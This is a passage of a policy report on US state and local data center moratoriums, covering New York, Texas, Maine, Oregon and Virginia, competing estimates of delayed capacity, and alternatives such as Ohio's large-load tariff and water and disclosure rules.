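State and local pauses have delayed only a small part of the data center construction planned in the United States. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 2.3 GW of the 21 GW in places with a moratorium was likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That estimate excludes a freeze on environmental permits in Texas, which could delay much more. These pauses are the closest available evidence of what a national moratorium might do, but most interrupt only certain approvals, and projects that already have permits can usually continue.

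### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first state to pause large data centers. The order applies to sites that use, or could use, at least 50 MW, and it covers expansions as well as new buildings. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside most permit applications that were still incomplete on that date. According to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the order does not affect local permits. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

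New York's executive order pauses data center permits issued by one agency. Developers whose applications were complete by 14 July can still get permits, and those who need no permit from that agency can build. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* notes that the order does not prohibit data center development. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* describes the order too broadly, as a one-year pause on building new data centers across the state.

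Law firms also describe the end date of New York's pause differently. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* says the pause lasts one year. Greenberg Traurig says it lasts until the Department of Public Service submits the final version of a statewide environmental study. The two dates could be far apart if the study runs late.

The study will examine data centers as a group, including their effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. State agencies will then use it when reviewing individual projects. Those reviews cannot go ahead in the meantime, so a developer with an incomplete application will probably wait longer than the pause lasts.

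Hochul's order also required officials to work on permanent rules. The state's economic development agency had until mid-September to advise communities on what to ask of developers, such as money for local infrastructure or help with energy bills. Other agencies must consider new water rules and a grid fund that data center applicants would pay into up front.

As of May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. That would pay for about 1 GW at roughly $10 million per megawatt, a common estimate for a data center without its AI chips. Many of the other requests were probably speculative or years from construction.

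### The stricter bill on Hochul's desk

New York's legislature had already passed a stronger measure on 4 June. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that it combines a one-year halt to permits with measures to protect households. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) names it as the Responsible Data Center Development Act and calls the governor's order narrower. The bill would apply to sites with a peak demand of at least 20 MW, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. Despite that headline, the governor had not yet signed the bill when the article appeared.

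In September the bill was one of many still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. Legislators had passed more than 750 bills during the session (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). On 2 December supporters rallied to urge Hochul to sign the bill (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). She has until the end of December to decide.

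Signing the bill would extend the pause to sites between 20 and 50 MW. It would also make the pause harder to undo, because a governor can cancel an executive order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a law. If the bill's one-year period starts when Hochul signs it, the pause would last until December 2027, about five months longer than under the order.

### Why Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium

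Maine came close to adopting a statewide moratorium before New York did. In April 2026 its legislature approved a bill that would have paused new data centers above 20 MW for 18 months while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers had refused to exempt a proposed redevelopment in the town of Jay. Legislators then failed to override the veto.

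Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council to recommend statewide rules. The state therefore got the study that the pause was meant to allow, even though the pause did not take effect. The tax incentives it ended might have attracted more projects.

The dispute over Jay suggests that a national moratorium would be hard to pass. Maine is a small state with few large data centers, yet one project was enough to defeat its moratorium. Hundreds of places, many with buildings already under construction, would ask Congress for similar exemptions, and the national bill includes none.

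### The Texas permit freeze

Texas matters far more to the industry. SemiAnalysis expects the state to account for close to 30 percent of the data center capacity added nationwide in 2028, or as much as 18 GW.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott tightened the rules for data centers in stages. In June 2026 he told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. The commission's chair replied in July that the legislature should give regulators more authority. On 3 August Abbott paused new grid connections while ERCOT audited planned projects. On 21 September he also ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers.

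The September order closed a loophole in the August one. Developers who could not connect to the grid might have built gas turbines on site, but the September order covers the air permits they would need from the environmental commission. It also covers diesel generators and the stormwater permits that large projects need before clearing land.

Texas is supposed to resume approving environmental permits for data centers only after two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the state's water planning board. Cobler (2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*) reports that officials want to know each project's electricity and water use, its owners, its tax breaks and its effects on the community. Developers already know most of this, so an audit could take much less time than writing new laws.

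The freeze did not stop all approvals at first. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the commission had approved at least six stormwater permits after Abbott's order. The commission replied that it had suspended them (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Public Citizen and the environmental data group FracTracker identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Some of these may have been routine steps that approved nothing.

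The two sides may also have understood the order differently. Abbott's instructions covered "all permits related to data center projects," while the commission said its pause covered construction and infrastructure "directly supporting data centers." A gas plant that sells power to both a data center and the public might fit the first description but not the second. If one state agency had trouble deciding which permits to stop, a federal department with no permit system for data centers would probably have more.

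ERCOT plans to file its audit report on 10 December, but the filing will not automatically restart permits. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculated before the election that some projects could absorb the interruption if permits restarted in December. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic challenger, campaigned on keeping approvals on hold until legislators gave communities a voice, protected households from higher bills and ended tax incentives.

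Like the national moratorium bill, that plan would end the pause only when lawmakers passed certain protections. The Texas legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. Barkin and colleagues estimate that the pause would last about eight months if it continued through the session, and close to a year if developers had to wait for new laws to take effect. But the legislature normally meets only every other year. If it didn't pass the protections during that session and nobody called a special session, they might not pass until 2029.

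### Oregon's freeze and Virginia's proposal

Oregon began by restricting data centers on state-owned land. On 30 July Governor Tina Kotek ordered officials to cancel the sale of a site in Salem, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, an article by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment. On 9 October the state extended its freeze to air and water discharge permits, which private projects may also need. The freeze ends on 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues.

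Virginia has more data centers than any other state but no statewide moratorium. State Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, has proposed a three-year moratorium starting on 1 July 2027. It would bar local governments from approving a rezoning, special use permit, site plan or plan of development for a data center (Scott, 2026, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*). A state legislature can order local officials to withhold these approvals, though Congress probably could not.

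Including site plans would make the halt unusually broad, because even a project that needs no rezoning usually needs an approved site plan. *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan, 2026) says the proposal would also stop state permits for data centers and related energy infrastructure. Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026) says the aim is to give Virginia time to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and electricity customers.

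Perry announced the bill more than eight months before the halt would begin. If the bill looks likely to pass, developers will have a strong reason to seek approvals early, and counties could approve more data centers in the first half of 2027 than they otherwise would.

Perry's is not the only proposal. The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reports that lawmakers have filed several bills for the session that starts in January. Governor Abigail Spanberger has so far preferred to reduce the secrecy around data centers, and Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy but stops short* (2026) reports that her plan does not include a moratorium.

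The state measures vary widely in what they would stop and for how long:

| State | Measure | What it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Order of July 2026, in force | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | One year, or until a state study is complete |
| New York | Bill awaiting the governor's decision | Permits for sites of 20 MW or more | One year |
| Maine | Bill vetoed in April 2026 | New sites above 20 MW | 18 months |
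| Texas | Orders of August and September 2026, in force | Grid connections and state environmental permits | Until the governor lifts it after two audits |
| Oregon | Freeze expanded in October 2026, in force | State land, air permits and water discharge permits | Until 1 July 2027 |
| Virginia | Bill proposed for 2027 | Local approvals, state permits and related energy projects | Three years |

In *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, Melissa Birchard of the Georgetown Climate Center calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" but argues that policymakers should distinguish them by their goals and other characteristics. A pause's goals help predict how long it will last. New York is using its pause to study data centers and write rules, which involves public comment and several agencies. Abbott's pause was meant to check information about specific projects. Birchard also suggests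 that, before resorting to a pause, governments could address some complaints by sharing more information, consulting residents, and reducing emissions and resource use.

### How many local pauses are there?

By early August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, as Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reports. Estimates of the total range from fewer than 200 to more than 500, mainly because they count different things:

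- **183 active moratoriums in early August.** This comes from a dashboard described in Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* and includes the statewide pauses in New York and Texas.
- **More than 530 local laws by mid-August.** Heatmap News, which Birchard cites, counted laws that ban data centers or restrict them in other ways.
- **More than 300 local moratoriums in October.** Tom's Hardware gives this figure in its report on the SemiAnalysis study.

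If the two August counts are both fairly complete, about two-thirds of the local laws were not active moratoriums at the time. A county that limits noise or requires a wide strip of land between servers and homes restricts data centers but still lets developers build them.

The number of moratoriums is clearly rising. Interconnected's dashboard listed 55 in April, and its total more than tripled over about the next four months. Some of that increase may reflect better tracking, since the newsletter's writer compiles the list with an AI model's help. The August and October figures come from different sources, so comparing them would not give a reliable growth rate.

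The 300 local governments with moratoriums make up less than 1 percent of the country's roughly 39,000 county, city and town governments. But because these moratoriums are concentrated where developers want to build, they cover areas with 21 GW of planned data centers.

### From a pause to permanent rules

Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium on 30 June 2026. After hearing from the public, the county also cut its power limit from 100 MW to 1 MW, according to Iceotope. The lower limit, about the power 800 households use, would affect nearly any commercial data center, while the original would have affected only very large projects. If the moratorium runs its full term, the county has until the end of 2027 to write permanent rules.

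La Crosse County, Wisconsin, set its limit at 2 MW and also halted any project that stores more than a petabyte of data. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, which fits on a few dozen large hard drives. A hospital or university could need that much storage without noticeably straining the grid, so the storage limit does little to address the usual complaints about electricity and water.

Most local moratoriums are too recent to have led to permanent rules, but San Angelo, Texas, has adopted the kind of rules that could replace a moratorium. The city requires closed-loop cooling, limits the first fill to 8 gallons per square foot, and limits the water added each year to 3 percent of what the loop holds. A 250,000-square-foot building could start with 2 million gallons and add 60,000 a year, about half of what an average family uses. If the yearly limit covers all cooling water, it effectively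 rules out evaporative cooling.

San Angelo's approach protects the town's water while still allowing construction, though it probably increases electricity use on hot days. Virginia's approach is more targeted: its new budget directs regulators to identify areas where cooling water is scarce. Neither approach requires stopping construction first. The case for a local pause is stronger where officials are facing a large application and have no rules to judge it by.

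### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chips and data centers to investors and technology companies, examined planned projects in areas with moratoriums. In October it found that the pauses would probably make three of them late. Those three have a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, or 11 percent of the 21 GW in those areas.

According to Tom's Hardware, the reason is that moratoriums miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline." Suppose a county stops approving rezonings for a year. A project that got its rezoning the previous month can continue. Another project just inside a city's limits may need approval from the city council instead. A third that won't need a rezoning for 18 months can continue its engineering studies and apply when the pause ends.

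A permit pause would also come too late to stop most of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open soon. Barkin and colleagues report that developers have started building roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies more than 24 GW in advanced construction across 40 campuses, most of which already have outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place.

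The moratoriums have had little effect on electricity demand so far. If the delayed 2.3 GW ran at half capacity on average, it would use about 10 TWh a year. Berkeley Lab expects US data centers to add 68 TWh in 2026.

The estimate warrants caution because SemiAnalysis sells the project data, so outsiders cannot check all of it. The firm has also publicly defended its forecasts of rapid growth against skeptics, which gives it some interest in finding that moratoriums do little. An audit of planned projects misses any that developers never proposed because they expected a pause, and that effect would appear only in later years.

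The amount of capacity facing delay is also growing. In September, SemiAnalysis had estimated that 1.5 GW out of 20 GW faced delay. So few projects are involved that one large site could explain most of the increase. Barkin and colleagues are more worried about 2028, when they expect 62.2 GW of new US capacity, most of which developers have not started building. Before the midterms, they calculated that states with about 30 GW of that total could have a governor who favored a pause. Actual delays would depend on which permits each project still needed, so the 30 GW is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

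### Why other estimates are so much larger

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimated that projects worth roughly $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. At $10 million per megawatt, that would be about 13 GW, more than five times SemiAnalysis's figure. The capacity would be much lower if developers' announced budgets included AI chips, which can cost several times as much as the building.

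Data Center Watch counts projects that met local opposition of any kind, which can include rejected rezonings, lawsuits and withdrawn applications, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums. Moratoriums seem to explain little of the $130 billion, since Interconnected's dashboard listed only 55 of them in April and no statewide pause existed until July.

A $5 billion project also adds the same amount to the dollar total whether the developer abandons it or opens it three months late. Data Center Watch sells its full report to companies worried about opposition, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risk. Its figure is still useful evidence that ordinary local decisions can stop or slow a lot of construction without a moratorium.

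The investment research firm Bernstein made the largest estimate, 38 GW of "stranded" capacity. The blog Live in the Future assumes all of it is delayed and calculates that the industry is losing $38 billion to $76 billion in revenue a year. This figure would be right only if every project would otherwise have opened on time and found customers. A project can also face opposition or sit in a county with a moratorium and still open on schedule.

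Bernstein's estimate of 38 GW in supposedly stuck data centers happens to equal the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, but SemiAnalysis is counting data centers that are nearly finished. Both figures could be accurate only if most of Bernstein's total was due after 2027.

| Estimate | Produced by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW | SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | Projects that a moratorium will probably delay, excluding the Texas permit freeze |
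| About $130 billion | Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition of any kind |
| 38 GW | Bernstein | Capacity described as "stranded" |

Shortages of power, equipment and workers were already slowing data center construction before most of the moratoriums existed, so a late project in a county with a moratorium is not necessarily late because of it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline, which found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were delayed. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

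SemiAnalysis has the best of these estimates for judging moratoriums because it checked whether each pause affected something the project needed. Its figure probably understates the total effect of local opposition and will soon be out of date if the Texas freeze continues.

### Have developers moved elsewhere?

Iceotope argues that projects relocate when a moratorium blocks them. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a count of projects that moved from a county with a moratorium to a new site. SemiAnalysis's findings suggest that most developers in moratorium areas have not needed to move.

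Moving can also take longer than waiting. A developer who leaves a county during a one-year pause has to find land and apply for a new grid connection, which may take several years. A developer who already has a second site may build there first, which would look like ordinary business planning. A three-year halt in Virginia would give developers a much stronger reason to go to another state.

National construction totals cannot show whether moratoriums push developers to build elsewhere. SemiAnalysis still expects record growth in 2027, but that would happen whether developers were relocating successfully or the pauses were not affecting their projects. A jump in applications in places such as New Mexico or Oklahoma soon after the Texas freeze would be better evidence of relocation, although both states also compete with Texas for projects in normal times.

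### How a national halt would differ

The moratorium bill would have a far larger immediate effect than the state pauses because it would stop construction itself, while they mostly withhold permits. Three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the leading states in 2027 is about 25 GW, and much of that would probably count as AI data centers under the bill. A national halt could stop about ten times as much capacity as SemiAnalysis expects the local moratoriums to delay. No state has tried to stop work at that many unfinished sites, so there is no evidence on how lenders, builders or courts would respond.

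Local pauses also cannot show whether a halt would lower electricity bills. A data center that moves from one county in PJM's region to another still adds to the demand that sets capacity prices for both, and none of the current pauses covers the whole region. A national moratorium would remove future projects from demand forecasts everywhere at once, which could reduce prices where power plants are scarce.

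No statewide pause has lasted long enough to show whether governments use the time well. New York's and Oregon's are both due to end in July 2027, and the Texas legislature will have finished its regular session by then. If those states have adopted workable rules, supporters of a national pause will have a much better example to cite. If officials simply extend the pauses, the industry will suspect even more strongly that a moratorium amounts to a ban.

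## Would a national pause work better than new rules?

For most of the December letter's complaints, rules aimed at a particular harm would probably work better than a national pause, and at a much lower cost. Wholesale electricity prices are the main exception, because they can rise with demand even if a utility divides the cost of its power lines fairly. A short pause can still help officials write rules. Ohio's largest utility stopped connecting new data centers for more than two years, then replaced the halt with contracts that require data centers to pay for most of the capacity they reserve.

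### The case for stopping first

A gas plant can run for 30 years or more and a transmission line for longer, but the AI chips they serve last about five years. Congress can change the rules later, but customers may still be paying off equipment built for a data center that has closed. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Texas would need $32.4 billion of transmission upgrades to serve 371 data center projects with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW.

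Regulators are approving this spending with poor information. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cites university researchers who expect data centers to raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by 2030. The Brookings Institution's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary so much because analysts can't see companies' data. A pause would give officials time to collect that data, but only a reporting requirement would make companies hand it over.

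Supporters also want a halt because it would give lawmakers leverage. Developers lose money while they wait, so they have a reason to accept terms they would otherwise resist. The threat of a pause already seems to have some of this effect. In September 2026, OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and several unions formed the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to help states write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return.

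The argument for a national pause is that local limits can push a project into a neighboring area. The AI Now Institute cites a data center that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. Electricity costs also spread across a whole utility region, so a town that refuses a data center may still pay for one nearby. The institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* extends this reasoning to states, which can lose projects to neighbors with weaker protections. Only Congress can set a rule that applies in every state.

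That argument is weaker where neighboring places also have limits. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found 603 local moratoriums and other restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026. Of those counties, 256 had no data center project on record, so many places had acted before a developer arrived. Miklian also notes that a company's threat to build elsewhere has little force against residents who want it to leave. But the study doesn't track where blocked projects go next, so it can't show how often the Memphis case recurs.

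### Demand for computing would continue

Brookings mainly objects that slowing construction will not stop the demand for more computing. It prefers disclosure, stronger oversight and mandatory protection for electricity customers. A pause would still postpone data centers' use of power and water, which would give some relief to a region short of either. The benefit would shrink if companies met the demand by using existing sites more heavily, or if they built the postponed projects all at once when the pause ended.

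Scarcity would also help whoever already owns data centers. Startups and universities mostly rent their computing power, often from large technology companies that compete with them in AI. During Singapore's pause, vacancy in its data centers fell below 2 percent and rents became some of the highest in the world, according to the property firm CBRE. The American moratorium bill would stop owners from upgrading their sites, but it would not limit what they charge.

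Supporters can reply that the same large companies are doing most of the new building, so unlimited construction might not help their smaller rivals much either. Congress could require fair access to existing computing capacity during a pause. But it would have to write that complicated regulation before the pause began, and the pause is supposed to give it time to write regulations.

### Would data centers move abroad?

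Robert Mayo, an economic researcher at North Dakota State University, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026) that every month of delay pushes investment toward China, Europe and the Middle East. Mayo does not estimate how much would move. Some of it could move fairly easily, since a company can train an AI model thousands of miles from its users. But banks and hospitals often need their data closer to where they operate, and the bill's export ban would make it harder to equip data centers overseas.

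How much this leakage matters depends on the complaint. A pause would spare American households the effect on their bills and water supplies even if every canceled project moved to another country. In that case, though, the climate would benefit only if the new locations had cleaner power. Suppose a pause stopped data centers that would have run on electricity from efficient gas plants, which emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If developers rebuilt 43 percent of that capacity abroad, where coal plants supplied the extra electricity at 930 grams per kilowatt-hour, the added emissions would cancel the entire saving.

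Researchers can predict these differences reasonably well. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) describes simulations that added a 200 MW data center to a grid at 1,000 random combinations of place and hour. Total emissions rose 14 percent more than the local emission rates had predicted. A government could use such estimates to steer construction toward cleaner parts of the grid, which a nationwide halt would not do.

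### Construction jobs and tax revenue

The jobs objection is the best supported by data. Goldman Sachs estimates data center construction jobs at 319,000 above trend, up from 212,000 in June, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cautions that this is not a count of actual workers. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market*, found that essentially all of 2026's net job growth in construction and manufacturing came from four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related projects. A sudden halt would therefore hurt a part of the labor market that has been offsetting weakness elsewhere.

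Few of these jobs last once the building opens. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors, compared with about 1,500 at the height of construction. At Food & Water Watch's figure of $54 million in investment per job, a $5 billion project would create about 93 jobs. In Maine, a state senator warned that the proposed moratorium would deprive the district of 100 long-term jobs at one site, according to Mayo. That many jobs would matter in a small town, but they are a poor return on public money if the state has to offer large tax breaks to get them.

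Virginia's audit commission put the cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers at $928 million in fiscal year 2023, up from the $673 million that Food & Water Watch cited for 2022. The state would not have collected all of that money without the exemption, because some developers would have built elsewhere.

Local governments often do better, since they can tax the buildings and the equipment inside them. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. A national pause would leave those places with their existing tax base, though aging servers lose taxable value quickly and owners could not install new ones. Places expecting their first data center would lose more. A one-year pause would mostly delay their data center revenue, while an indefinite one could eliminate it.

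### Where unions, environmental groups and economists stand

Most building trades unions oppose a pause. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told its about 900,000 members in a memo to lobby Congress against bans and for strong labor standards. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* quotes the union's warning that bans would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers." IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) adds that its manufacturing members also make transformers, switchgear and batteries for data centers. The IBEW has joined the American Infrastructure Alliance, along with unions of ironworkers, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers and insulators.

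These unions have an unusually large stake in data center construction. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites a contractors' survey in which about a third of that construction was union, three times the rate for construction as a whole. Roughly 700 union members were already working at one OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan.

SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026), from an association of sheet metal contractors, credits labor groups with weakening or helping defeat restrictions in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Colorado and Maine. They failed to prevent the governor's pause in New York. The head of Long Island's building trades council wrote that the pause ignored safeguards the state already had (Aracich, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*, 2026).

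Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members. A speaker from National Nurses United joined Sanders at an April press conference and called the growth of AI data centers a public health and workers' rights crisis. Jacobin attributes the split to construction workers getting the new jobs while office workers may lose theirs. To appeal to both groups, the moratorium bill would require union labor at any data center built after the pause, but so far the building trades have preferred the jobs they have now.

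Groups that campaign for clean energy are split too. 350.org wants a halt, while the Natural Resources Defense Council and the national Sierra Club would rather set conditions on construction.

Economists have studied electricity prices more than moratoriums, and some of their research weighs against a national pause. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent, but that power shortages could reverse the effect, as they have in PJM's region. A national pause would give up the savings in places with spare capacity to prevent higher prices in places without it. Economists usually recommend charging customers for the costs they cause, which is the idea behind large-load tariffs.

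### Would the pause end?

The national bill sets no end date, so a company deciding where to invest would have little reason to treat the pause differently from a ban. Local moratoriums usually have a time limit. The AI Now Institute recommends that they last at least 180 days, to give residents time to take part.

Even a short pause can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, stopped approving data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for one year, then permanently prohibited those above 12,500. Supporters could fairly say that a pause should work this way, since the town studied the issue and decided it did not want large data centers. Because the ban is permanent, developers also know what they can build there.

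Companies may simply wait out a moratorium that has a fixed end date. Congress could reduce that risk by also writing default rules that would take effect on that date if it hadn't passed others. Developers would then know when construction could resume, and lawmakers who wanted weaker rules would have to vote for them.

### What the alternatives could fix

Many people who oppose a pause still want more regulation. In *No Free Ride*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Schmidt (2026) argues that communities should not have to choose between refusing growth and accepting it on any terms. Supporters of a pause want many of the same rules. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) covers limits on water, energy and noise as well as moratoriums.

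| Alternative | What it could fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Households paying for data centers' power lines | Higher wholesale prices |
| New clean power | Emissions, and some of the pressure on wholesale prices | Water used for cooling |
| Flexible operation | Shortages at peak hours | Most of the electricity use |
| Water limits | Strain on a town's supply | Water used at power plants |
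| Disclosure | Poor information about use and costs | The use and costs themselves |
| Ending subsidies | Lost tax revenue | Bills, water and emissions |

None of these rules would protect office workers from AI, the subject of the letter's fifth complaint, but a halt to construction probably wouldn't either.

### How Ohio replaced a pause with a tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that the utility had requests from 50 customers totaling 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand. In May 2024 the utility proposed a special tariff. Microsoft, Google and Amazon backed one version of the terms, while AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and the regulator's staff backed another. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, or PUCO (2025),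 took about 14 months to settle this fairly narrow question. In July 2025 it adopted the second version and ordered the utility to lift its moratorium as soon as possible.

The tariff applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. It is meant to make developers pay for the power lines they request, even if their data centers use less electricity than planned. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) identifies shared transmission and generation costs as the main way a large data center can raise other people's rates.

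Suppose a developer signs a contract for 100 MW and takes the full four years allowed to reach that level. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the contract would last 12 years. Applying the tariff's formula to the lowest contract capacity allowed in each year gives these minimums:

| Contract year | Contract capacity | Minimum billed demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 36.25 MW |
| 2 | 65 MW | 49 MW |
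| 3 | 80 MW | 62.5 MW |
| 4 | 90 MW | 72.5 MW |
| 5 to 12 | 100 MW | 82.5 MW |

If the charge were $10 a month per kilowatt, a round number for illustration, the developer would owe at least $825,000 a month from year five, even if the data center needed only 40 MW, which would otherwise cost $400,000. The minimum payments would total about $106 million over the life of the contract. Unless the company had a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it would have to guarantee half of that, $53 million, when it signed.

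The developer could leave after the ninth year by paying an exit fee of nearly $30 million, but it would save nothing, because the fee equals the minimum charges it would owe for the last three years anyway. If it canceled before the lines were in service, it would have to repay everything the utility had spent building them.

### Did the tariff work?

Many developers lost interest once they had to commit money. Developers paid for engineering studies on only 13 GW of the original 30 GW, and had signed contracts for 5.6 GW by February 2026. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. Manufacturers, who are challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, reply that the 30 GW was never a real forecast. They also say the utility has not reduced the forecast it gives PJM, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If they are right,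 the tariff has not yet lowered capacity auction prices, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects.

The tariff also took effect after AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 GW of data centers, about two-thirds of the nearly 18 GW under contract. Those customers are exempt for now, although a new rate case could end the exemption. Supporters of an early pause could cite the exemption as a reason not to wait for the rules.

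The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff's terms would drive data centers to other states. That hasn't happened on any obvious scale. In October, AEP Ohio's parent company reported that its large customers had contracted for 84 GW across all the states it serves, up 22 percent. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, attributes the increase mainly to one 10.4 GW project in Ohio, nearly twice the total capacity signed under the tariff by February. The tariff can discourage speculators, but wealthy developers can afford it, so it does little to limit total growth.

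### Why a fair tariff does not stop prices rising

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own the power plants that supply it, so its tariff mainly covers the cost of the wires. In August 2026 Ohio's regulators ordered the utility to buy power separately for growing data centers on its default rate and bill them for all of it, according to the Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). This keeps the cost of those purchases off other customers' bills. But the data centers still compete with everyone else for electricity from the same power plants, which can push up the market price.

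The Texas study by Zhou and colleagues shows how large that effect could be. With all 38.9 GW in place, households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in a peak season like that of 2023, or about $14 a month at average national use. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents of the increase, and transmission charges for the other 0.52. Under the study's main rule for sharing costs, data centers pay $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion that the new transmission costs each year. A tariff that made them pay the full transmission cost would still leave households with 68 percent of the increase.

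A pause would hold down wholesale prices for as long as it lasted. Slowing construction might help less, because the modeled wholesale increase is still 0.71 cents with half the data center demand. The results cover one state from May to October and assume that all the announced projects open. With weather from other recent years, the total increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

### Requiring new power and flexible operation

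Adding supply is the other way to keep wholesale prices down. When Zhou and colleagues let developers in their model build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase for households fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. The model added 26.9 GW of these plants, which would emit about 57 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60 percent of capacity. That is nearly as much as Berkeley Lab estimated for all US data centers in 2023.

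A rule that data centers must bring their own power would help with bills, but unless it required clean power, it would increase the fossil fuel use that the groups object to in their letter. The power would also have to come from new plants, not ones that already supply other customers.

Data centers could also reduce their demand during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power. They can postpone some computing, move it to another site, or switch to batteries and generators. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) examines 49 GW of additional data center demand in 2030. If developers built where the grid had the most room, data centers would have to give up less than 0.1 percent of their annual electricity, equivalent to shutting down completely for under nine hours a year.

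The results are much less favorable at the sites developers have announced. In most regions, even the part of that demand the grid could serve with limited cuts would have to fall by more than 90 percent in at least one hour. Few operators could do that without backup power, and diesel generators would add to local air pollution. Flexible operation is most useful as a reason to build in better places, which a utility could encourage by connecting flexible projects there first.

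### Water limits, disclosure and subsidies

Water rules are simpler because a local utility can refuse to supply more than it has. A limit on the busiest day's use, like the one in West Des Moines, addresses the main risk directly. Reporting rules would make such limits easier to set and enforce. Congress could require reports of monthly and peak water use without delaying construction.

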